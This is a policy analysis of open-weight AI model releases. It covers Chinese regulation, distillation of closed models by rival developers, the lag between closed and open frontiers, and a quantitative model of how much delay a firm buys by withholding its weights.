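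Some Chinese scholars nevertheless want the state to restrict the most dangerous releases. At a discussion held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

1. Developers would register basic, general-purpose open technology with the authorities.
2. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
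3. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed, or developers would open it only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposes a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or whose published weights could be used to find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the last condition would cover GLM-5.3 and probably most recent flagship models.

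By late July a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public. Cheung and Wang take this as a sign that Beijing is moving towards such a system, but note that it had not reached legislation by August.

The Commerce Ministry has also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on their most advanced models, Reuters reported in July. CNAS (2026) says they discussed overseas access and that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. That suggests the government wants to keep valuable technology in China as much as it fears misuse, though a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* says the motive is unclear. The motive matters because a government worried about losing technology might restrict a model that poses little danger,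 while one worried about hacking would look first at models like GLM-5.3.

China's main public guidance on AI risk comes from TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the committee's first AI Safety Governance Framework as closer to a declaration of goals and principles. Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, after small open models had made the technology easier for more people to use. Version 3.0 came out in September 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump. The frameworks guide companies and standards drafters, but they are neither laws nor commitments by developers to withhold particular models.

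### The evidence against an imminent clampdown

Graham Webster of Stanford University argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that foreign observers have been predicting a Chinese clampdown since R1, but the releases have kept coming. Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026 encouraged open source but also called for measures against loss of control. Webster sees an unresolved tension between these aims, and expects officials to favour control only when risks they can't reduce outweigh the benefits.

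Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Chinese officials to restrict open weights, because they already monitor the country's internet closely. He thinks hacking could, since someone might use a Chinese model to damage Chinese systems or to carry out an attack abroad that embarrasses the country. But China was already vulnerable to foreign intelligence services, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. A demonstration that AI could help create a new pathogen might also change officials' minds. Even then, they could require cleaner training data or better refusals instead of banning open weights.

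The lag gives Beijing another reason to wait. If a new capability is likely to cause trouble in American models first, Chinese officials can watch what happens and still block the next open release at home. This is a reasonable strategy for a government whose companies trail the frontier, but it depends on American companies noticing the danger and disclosing it. It would also fail if the danger came from the way people adapt open weights, because nobody can observe that in a closed model.

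Lawfare contributors expect Chinese regulators to rein in very capable models eventually, because criminals will use open weights for hacking and some of the attacks will make the Communist Party look bad. Webster also expects officials to act above some level of risk, so he and the contributors differ mainly on how soon a model will reach that level.

The record up to December 2026 favours Webster's view. Concordia AI judged in late October that China's new export controls on AI did not mean the end of open weights. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than a week later. Alibaba, one of the companies the ministry had consulted, kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, and DeepSeek set its conditions in December. Official pressure could have influenced either decision, but there is no public evidence that it did, and Alibaba had an obvious commercial reason to keep its model closed.

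## Whether rivals' progress depends on what others release

The replacement view depends on the assumption that if a firm withholds its model, rivals will reach the same level of ability just as soon. This is only partly true, because every leading developer has learned from others. Chinese developers learned a lot from Llama at first. They now seem to gain more from closed models and from each other's published research, so a Western firm that withholds open weights probably slows them less than it would have in 2023.

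### What developers took from open releases

A Chinese developer could borrow from Llama in two ways. It could train Meta's weights further, which was quick and cheap, or copy the design in Meta's paper and train new weights from scratch. DeepSeek copied the design. According to its first paper on a large language model, from January 2024, the model's detailed design largely followed Llama's, but DeepSeek trained it on 2 trillion tokens from scratch. Alibaba also adopted much of Llama's design for the first Qwen models. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that China's best models did not depend on American-trained ones for long.

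Even if Meta had withheld Llama's weights, rivals could have learned the design from its published paper. Most of that design came from earlier research. Llama's method of tracking word order, for example, came from researchers at a company in Shenzhen. Chinese developers would probably have developed a similar design without Llama, though having a working model saved them some failed experiments.

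Other developers later drew on DeepSeek's papers. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek's V3, and Z.AI's GLM-5 used a DeepSeek method that reduces the computation needed to process long texts. If DeepSeek withheld its research as well as its weights, it could slow its Chinese competitors more than Meta could by doing the same.

The small versions of R1 show how much a model can gain from a stronger one. DeepSeek made them by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own solutions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts this at around 4 billion tokens, compared with the trillions used in a model's original training. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen version then solved 72.6 per cent of the AIME mathematics problems, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 per cent.

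DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's solutions, and that version reached only 47 per cent. This is good evidence that a small model benefits from a strong teacher. But R1 itself didn't depend on Qwen, because DeepSeek had built it on V3. If Alibaba had withheld Qwen2.5, DeepSeek would still have produced R1, but without some of its small versions.

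By 2026 American companies, including the makers of Cursor, were borrowing from Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Western developers can legally learn from Chinese open models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs. Moonshot could therefore slow some American developers by withholding its weights. Meta or Mistral could do little to slow Moonshot, which already has a stronger model than either has released.

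The answer would be different for a firm about to publish the best model in the world. Rivals could download the model and train their own on its outputs for as long as they liked, and no company could close their accounts. They could also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which is more informative than the finished text. Withholding the weights would therefore deny rivals something they couldn't get elsewhere.

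### What developers take from closed models

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. OpenAI and Google also said that month that Chinese companies were copying from their models, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The White House made a similar accusation in an April memo, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

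In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese developers. The table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges, each a request and Claude's reply.

| Developer | Announced in February 2026 | Announced in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
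| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| Z.AI | None | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The seventh developer, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The counts cover different periods, so they don't show who copied most. They may also overstate how much material went into training. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected.

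Anthropic says it identified the companies through network addresses and account records, sometimes with help from other firms that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But American officials have also accused Chinese developers of distillation. On 8 September three security agencies said six of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. According to CyberScoop, the agencies took the scale of the activity as a sign that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI.

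The developers have said little in reply. The three companies accused in February had not responded when TechInformed published its report. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba did not answer the state newspaper Global Times about Anthropic's first accusation against it in June. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Finance.ua's *США обвинили DeepSeek, Alibaba и еще четыре компании в копировании американских ИИ-моделей* reports that the companies named in September didn't respond to press enquiries either.

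China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate against any sanctions (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't answer the charge that the accused companies used fake accounts to get around Anthropic's rules.

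The evidence that Z.AI built GLM-5.2 by distilling other models is weaker. Graphistry, which makes software for security investigators, suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. GLM-5.2 had done about as well as leading American models on Graphistry's tests, but similar scores don't prove copying. Z.AI did not respond to Axios. Anthropic later described a ten-day Z.AI campaign against Opus 4.8 in June, the month GLM-5.2 came out, but did not connect the campaign with GLM-5.2, and Z.AI could have been collecting data for a later model.

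In its account of GLM-5.3, Anthropic says Z.AI first tried to learn hacking skills from Fable 5 but gave up because the model's safeguards made the answers less useful. Z.AI's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker safeguards. If this is accurate, a closed developer can protect its own model, but a rival can turn to a less careful developer. Closed developers would have to tighten access together to slow the followers much.

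Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected users and has seen no attempts to distill it. Z.AI still nearly matched it at building exploits within about five months. This is weak evidence about whether withholding a model slows rivals, because for most of that time OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking ability.

### How much distillation shortens the lag

In February, Anthropic said that Chinese developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it gave no measurement of that part. The number of exchanges doesn't measure it either, because a few well-chosen examples may teach a model more than millions of routine ones.

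Epoch AI guessed that for a developer with a tenth of a rival's computing power, distillation makes the disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't remove it. It called the evidence patchy. One piece of evidence was Ai2's Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. But distillation was one part of Olmo 3's training, so it may account for much less than the whole saving.

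The amount of data is probably not the main obstacle. Lambert has suggested that one exchange with Claude might contain 10,000 tokens. At that rate, 10 million exchanges would give MiniMax 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for R1's small versions. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion. Those exchanges could have helped with particular skills but are unlikely to explain DeepSeek's overall position, though DeepSeek may have copied from other models too.

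Distillation also has limits. Epoch AI notes that distilled models may do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse on others, which would fit open models' weaker results on private tests. A developer still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well on many kinds of task. The White House memo said that distilled models don't reproduce the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disagrees and gives GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. If a distilled model can outperform the original, its developer must have contributed something beyond distillation.

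Followers also have other ways to catch up. In Interconnects AI, Lambert reports that leading American companies pay enormous sums for new practice tasks and data, which followers, often Chinese, later buy at a steep discount. He thinks people who focus on distillation miss how often the followers' methods change.

A developer could measure what distillation contributes by training two copies of the same base model with equal computing power, including a stronger model's answers in the data for only one. The developer would then give both the same private tests and convert the difference in scores into months. If distillation added 2.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, the gain would equal about two months of progress at the recent rate.

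DeepSeek's comparison of the two Qwen models came close to this test, but it used a small model and public tests. Nobody has published an equivalent for a flagship model. Anthropic says it found in its own research significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, but it has not said how large the gains were. Another test would be whether the lag grew after all the leading closed developers blocked distillation at once, which they have not done.

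### Computing power and developers' own work

Followers also make progress that no other firm could prevent by withholding a model. One way to judge how much of their progress is their own is to compare how much computing their models took to train. Researchers count this in arithmetic operations, and a common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek trained V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the later V3.2 and several other models.

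| Model | Released | Operations (× 10²⁴) | Confidence in the estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | Likely | 126.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 4.8 | Likely | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 | Confident | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | Likely | 148.2 |

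By these figures, DeepSeek used about a sixteenth as much computing as GPT-5 took and came within 3.5 points of its score four months later. The exact ratio is uncertain because OpenAI has not published the information needed to estimate GPT-5's computing. The comparison with GPT-4 is firmer, and there V3.2 took a fifth as much computing and scored about 20 points higher. In less than three years, then, developers had found much more efficient ways to train models.

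Distillation probably accounts for some of that efficiency, but the result for gpt-oss-120b suggests that it isn't enough. OpenAI could train gpt-oss-120b on its own best models' answers without having to hide it. It used about as much computing as Alibaba did for the updated Qwen3, released 11 days earlier, yet its model scored five points lower. The comparison is imperfect because gpt-oss-120b is a smaller model and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Still, the lower score is hard to explain if access to a strong teacher is what matters most.

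The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Those two companies spent more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would have had little reason to do if they could simply copy other developers' work.

Even so, a follower's own research benefits from knowing what others have achieved. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of its design. Several companies likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. A firm that withholds a model but announces what it can do may therefore help its rivals. This is a problem for the preparation view, which holds that firms should publish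 such results early so that defenders have time to act.

Followers don't always need a large new training run to make such progress. Z.AI kept GLM-5.2's base model for GLM-5.3 and says that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage in which a developer trains a model on particular tasks. Z.AI reports in *GLM-5.3* that the score on Terminal Bench 3.0, which tests work with command-line tools, rose from 4.6 to 28.3.

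Post-training is also the stage in which distilled data is most useful, and Z.AI's model card lists no source for the data. The gains could have come from Z.AI's own research, from American closed models, or from both. If they came mainly from its own research, no other firm's restraint would have delayed GLM-5.3 much, but if they came mainly from distillation, closed developers could have delayed it by protecting their models better. Meta and Mistral could have done little either way, because neither had released an open model strong enough for Z.AI to distill those skills from.

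## How much delay one firm buys by withholding its weights

The delay a firm buys by withholding its weights runs from the date it could have released them to the date another developer releases an equally capable open-weight model. As a formula:

delay bought = the larger of zero and (rival's release date − date the firm could have released)

The delay is zero if a rival has already released such a model. The rival's date should be the day people can download its weights, since nobody can retrain a model that a company has only announced. The firm's date should be the day it would have finished preparing an open release, including any extra safety training. Outsiders usually have to guess that date from the day the firm launched the model as a service.

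### Behind, ahead and at the closed frontier

The delay depends mostly on how the firm's model compares with what others have released. The table shows the delay for four past models, calculated using scores from Epoch AI's capabilities index as of 1 September 2026. OpenAI kept GPT-5 closed. The developers of the other three models released the weights, so the last column shows how much delay they would have caused by withholding them.

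| Firm's position | Model and date | Score | First open model from another developer to match it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the open frontier | gpt-oss-120b, 5 August 2025 | 140.7 | DeepSeek R1 update, 28 May 2025 (142.0) | None |
| Head of the open frontier | Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | 129.0 | Qwen2.5-72B, 19 September 2024 (129.1) | 58 days |
| Head of the open frontier | DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | Kimi K2, 12 July 2025 (140.6) | 173 days |
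| Closed frontier | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 (150.9) | 243 days |

Withholding gpt-oss-120b would have delayed almost nobody's access to that level of general ability, because DeepSeek had released a better model ten weeks earlier. The exception is people with little hardware. OpenAI's model is less than a fifth the size of DeepSeek's, so someone with a single data-centre chip could run OpenAI's model but not DeepSeek's. That person would have had to wait until a rival released a model as capable and as small.

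If the firm with the best open-weight model had withheld its weights, it would have delayed open access to that level of performance until another developer caught up. The delay would have been two months for Llama 3.1 and almost six for R1, but these figures depend on tiny differences in score. Alibaba's Qwen3, released on 28 April 2025, scored 0.08 points less than R1. If Qwen3 counts as equal, R1's delay falls from 173 days to 98.

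A firm at the closed frontier that withholds its weights delays open access to that level of capability by the full lag between closed and open models, which was eight months for GPT-5. Epoch AI lists 13 closed models that set a record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026. By the end of July 2026, open developers had matched ten of them, after 116 to 286 days. The average lag was 206 days, or just under seven months, which may be too low because it leaves out the three models that open developers had not matched.

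One firm's decision to withhold its weights accounts for only part of that delay. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but no model since has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. Other closed developers therefore reached GPT-5's level well before any open one did. If one of them had published its weights, the delay from OpenAI withholding its own would have ended then.

All these figures assume that rivals would have released on the same dates even if the firm had withheld its weights. The assumption is weakest for R1, because Moonshot and Alibaba learned from DeepSeek's published research and might have needed longer without it. Withholding could also lead rivals to release sooner, to fill the gap in the market, or later, because they would have nobody to match.

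### Why the number of rivals matters

A firm deciding whether to withhold a model doesn't know when a rival will catch up, so it has to estimate how long each rival might take and how soon the first will catch up.

Suppose each rival needs a random time averaging 12 months, and the rivals work independently. Suppose also that the times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a rival that hasn't released yet is equally likely to do so in any coming month, however long it has been working. The chance that one rival is still not ready after *t* months is then e^(−t/12), where e is about 2.718. The delay continues only if all *n* rivals are still not ready, so their chances multiply:

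chance that the delay lasts longer than *t* months = (e^(−t/12))ⁿ = e^(−nt/12)

The delay also follows an exponential distribution, with an average of 12/*n* months for *n* rivals. The average is 12 months with one rival and 3 months with four, even though no individual rival is any faster. The chance that the delay lasts more than six months falls from 61 per cent with one rival to 14 per cent with four.

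Each additional rival makes less difference than the one before. A second rival shortens the average delay by six months, but a fifth shortens it by only about two and a half weeks. A firm also gains more delay by withholding its weights when its rivals withhold theirs. If one of four rivals does so, the average delay rises from 3 months to 4, and if three do, it rises to 12.

The exponential distribution exaggerates the effect of the number of rivals, because it allows some to finish almost at once. If every rival took exactly 12 months, the delay would be 12 months no matter how many there were. If each took between 6 and 18 months, with every length in that range equally likely, the average delay with four rivals would be 8.4 months.

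Real rivals also aren't independent. They read the same papers, use similar chips and may train on the outputs of the same closed models. Suppose each rival spends an average of 6 months waiting for something they all need, such as a published training method, and then an average of 6 months on its own work. Only the second part gets shorter as the number of rivals grows:

average delay = 6 + 6/*n* months

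| Rivals | Average delay if they are independent | Average delay if half the time is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 4 | 3 months | 7.5 months |
| 6 | 2 months | 7 months |

At least half a dozen companies were publishing very large models by late 2026, but they may not catch up as quickly as six independent rivals would, because they share inputs. Shared inputs also make the delay harder to predict. An order from Beijing could hold up most of these companies at once, and a published breakthrough could speed up all of them. If the rivals are waiting to learn from the withheld model's weights, withholding them lengthens the part of the delay that they all share.

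### The case of Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, which was its first model without open weights, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Meta had published the weights of its earlier models, so the launch date is a reasonable estimate of when it could have released Muse Spark's. The true date may be somewhat later, since Meta gave the open version of Muse Spark 1.2 additional safety training. Meta may also have had commercial reasons for keeping the model closed, but these don't affect the calculation.

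In May, Epoch AI gave Muse Spark a score of 155.1 on its index. The best open-weight model when Muse Spark launched was Z.AI's GLM-5.1, released the day before, which scored 149.9. The 5.2-point lead was substantial. Epoch AI says that when the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of task a model could complete.

The first open-weight model to reach 155 in the September table is Kimi K3, with 157.3. Epoch AI dates K3 to 16 July, when Moonshot announced it. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, as Chang (2026), in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, reported. That gives:

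8 April to 27 July = 110 days, or 3.6 months

Meta could have made a fairly good forecast of this in April. Epoch AI finds that the closed frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the open frontier would gain five points in about 4.3 months. Mowshowitz observes that K3's preliminary score was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. But Fortune (2026) reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. A firm that relied on expert opinion might therefore have expected a longer delay than one that extended the trend.

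The error bars make the 110-day estimate much less certain than it looks. Epoch AI fits the scores of all models together, so a model's score can change when new tests or models are added, even if its own results stay the same. By September, Muse Spark's score had dropped to 152.6, with a 90 per cent interval of 150.7 to 156.6. The next table shows how the delay changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | First open model to match Muse Spark | Delay |
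|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark is at the bottom of its range (150.7) | GLM-5.1 (150.9), 7 April | None |
| GLM-5.2 counts as equal, at 152.0 against 152.6 | GLM-5.2, 16 June | 69 days |
| Muse Spark has its September score (152.6) or its May score (155.1) | Kimi K3 (157.3), 27 July | 110 days |
| Muse Spark is at the top of its range (156.6) and K3 at the bottom of its own (154.7) | None by 1 September | At least 146 days |

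The delay could therefore have been anything from zero to five months or more. The extremes are unlikely, because each requires the scores to be wrong in a particular direction. Epoch AI already recalculates the index 500 times from random samples of the data. Finding the first open model to match Muse Spark in each recalculation would give 500 delays, and their spread would provide a better interval.

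Models with equal general ability can also differ in how dangerous they are. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that K3 was far behind the best closed models in hacking and mathematics. If Muse Spark was better than K3 at hacking, then K3's release didn't end the delay for hackers. To find out, testers would have to run both models on a test like ExploitBench.

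The September table also shows that if Moonshot had withheld K3's weights, an open model would have reached Muse Spark's May score only 17 days later. On 13 August, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max (156.4) and DeepSeek released the final V4 Pro (155.2), so an open model would still have reached that score after 127 days. But no other open model in the table had matched K3's own score of 157.3, so withholding K3 would have delayed that level for longer.

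### What Western firms could have delayed

The 17-benchmark study of the lag in general ability, which covers several years, repeated its analysis using only Chinese open-weight models. Excluding Western models made the lag notably longer before July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, but with a few exceptions it made little difference after that.

Until mid-2024, Western firms could have kept open models further behind the closed frontier by withholding their weights. Since then, withholding them would have done little to delay gains in open models' general ability, even if all the firms had acted together. A single firm acting alone could not have caused a longer delay than the whole group.

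The researchers removed Western models from their data, but they couldn't remove what Chinese developers had learned from those models. Their analysis treats a Chinese model whose makers studied Llama as if they had never seen it, so it underestimates the delay that Western firms could have caused by withholding their weights. This matters most for 2023 and early 2024, when Chinese developers borrowed most from Llama. The study also measures general ability, so a Western firm that was first to publish a model with a new level of hacking ability might still have made a large difference.

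Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, simulating a well-funded attacker. They describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and find hidden text. They then compared the retrained versions with other companies' open models and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

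The retrained versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already judged below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the open frontier by much. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

Comparing gpt-oss with other open models is one way to estimate the delay. If people could already download models nearly as dangerous, OpenAI would have gained little time by withholding gpt-oss. The study is better suited to this question than a general index because it measures the abilities OpenAI was worried about and allows for retraining by an attacker. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and several slightly more dangerous releases in a row can add up to a large increase in risk.

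OpenAI also used o3 as a comparison, which partly guards against this accumulation because the threshold OpenAI applied to o3 doesn't rise each time a rival publishes a stronger model.

### What a delay is worth

While a firm withholds its weights, criminals can't misuse them and honest users can't benefit from them. Both effects last only as long as the delay, so a short delay prevents little harm and costs users little. Two other effects can last longer. Defenders may have fixed weaknesses that would otherwise still exist, and users who moved to another developer may not come back. Put together:

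net value = delay × (harm averted per month − benefit forgone per month) + lasting protection − lasting loss of users and influence

Suppose each month of delay averts 10 units of harm and forgoes 6 units of benefit, the lasting loss is 20 units, and defenders do nothing with the time. Muse Spark's delay of 3.6 months would then have a net value of 3.6 × 4 − 20 = −5.6 units. The net value would reach zero at five months and 28 units at 12 months. If defenders used the 3.6 months to achieve lasting protection worth 10 units, the net value of that delay would rise to +4.4 units.

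These numbers are invented, and no good estimates exist to replace them. But the formula shows that a firm whose restraint causes no delay can still lose users and gains nothing in return. Withholding a harmless model gives up more benefit than the harm it prevents, so a longer delay makes things worse.

#### Benefits and users

How much people lose when a firm withholds its newest model depends on what they can use instead. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says cheaper models are capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less than the best ones. People with such tasks lose little because they can use an older open model, but those who need the strongest model they can run privately lose much more.

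Running costs also limit the benefit. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* predicts that cloud providers and larger companies will be the first to offer K3 at scale, so few individuals would have noticed a delay of a few months. The cost also keeps many criminals from running the model, so a delay would have averted less harm.

In a July 2026 letter described by Digital Trends, about 50 companies, including OpenAI and Google, urged the American government not to place sweeping restrictions on downloadable models. The benefits they listed come from open models as a whole, but a firm that withholds one model removes only the benefits that existing open models can't supply.

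AI firms clearly expect openness to win users. WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) reports that Moonshot published K3's weights to broaden its user base, and that its founder, Yang Zhilin, wants to attract people by being more open than his American competitors. It is less certain that those users will stay. A firm that returns with a better model may win back customers of hosting services, but probably not companies that have built products on a rival's model. Muse Spark offers little evidence either way, because Meta had been losing developers for well over a year before it withheld a model's weights.

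The formula leaves out any effect on the speed of AI development. In Interconnects, Lambert quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", and interprets this as a point about economics. Open models may take revenue that closed developers would otherwise spend on building stronger models. If so, a firm that withholds its weights could help closed developers advance faster, though one model is unlikely to matter much.

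#### Whether defenders use the time

A delay brings lasting protection only if someone acts during it. Suppose a repair for a software flaw is available when the delay begins, and half of the systems that still need it install it in each fixed period. Then:

share still vulnerable = 0.5^(delay ÷ time for half to install the repair)

If half of the remaining vulnerable systems are patched every two months, about 29 per cent are still vulnerable after a 110-day delay, compared with 85 per cent after a two-week delay like Z.AI's with GLM-5.3. Hospitals and factories with old equipment might take a year to patch half of their systems, which would leave 81 per cent vulnerable after 110 days. A delay long enough to protect most web browsers can therefore still leave most hospitals vulnerable.

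Defenders also need to know which flaws to repair. A firm can help by giving them the model early, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through a programme for makers of critical infrastructure. If it withholds the model and tells nobody the test results, defenders can't prepare for that model's abilities, and the delay only postpones the harm.

Postponing harm may still be worthwhile when the possible harm is very large. Delaying the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might bring little lasting protection, because a few months is too short to develop a vaccine. But if the model raised the monthly risk of an epidemic even slightly, four months without that extra risk could be worth more than the benefits users gave up.

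### How the three views fare

The replacement view is right about a firm behind the open frontier. OpenAI would have caused almost no delay by withholding gpt-oss-120b, and the results for Chinese models alone suggest that Western firms have had little power to delay general ability since mid-2024. The view is wrong about a firm at the closed frontier, where the delay has usually been four to nine months. These figures fit Zuckerberg's claim that developers copy each other within months and his conclusion that withholding isn't a long-term answer, but months can be long enough to fix a lot of software.

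The preparation view depends on a delay long enough for defenders to act. A firm at the closed frontier can usually provide that for software, but a firm leading the open frontier can't count on it, because the delay there varies from weeks to almost six months. The view is weaker because a long delay requires several firms to withhold their weights. OpenAI's eight-month delay with GPT-5 lasted only because other closed developers did the same. Any of them could have ended it by publishing weights, so a single firm at the closed frontier has more power to shorten the preparation period than to lengthen it.

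The influence view is most convincing when the delay is shortest, because a shorter delay doesn't reduce the lasting loss of users. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss-120b, it would have given up the most downloaded model family in its size class and caused almost no delay. The view is weaker for a company like Anthropic, which has never had open-weight users to lose. It is also weaker when a firm withholds its weights only until a rival catches up, since fewer users will have built products on other models by then.

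A firm that withholds its weights can limit its losses by reconsidering as soon as a rival publishes an equal model. By the general index, K3 reached Muse Spark's level on 27 July, but Meta didn't release an open flagship until 15 October, 80 days later. Unless Muse Spark was more dangerous than K3 in some particular way, withholding its weights during those 80 days gave Meta's users a reason to leave without keeping that level of ability from anyone.
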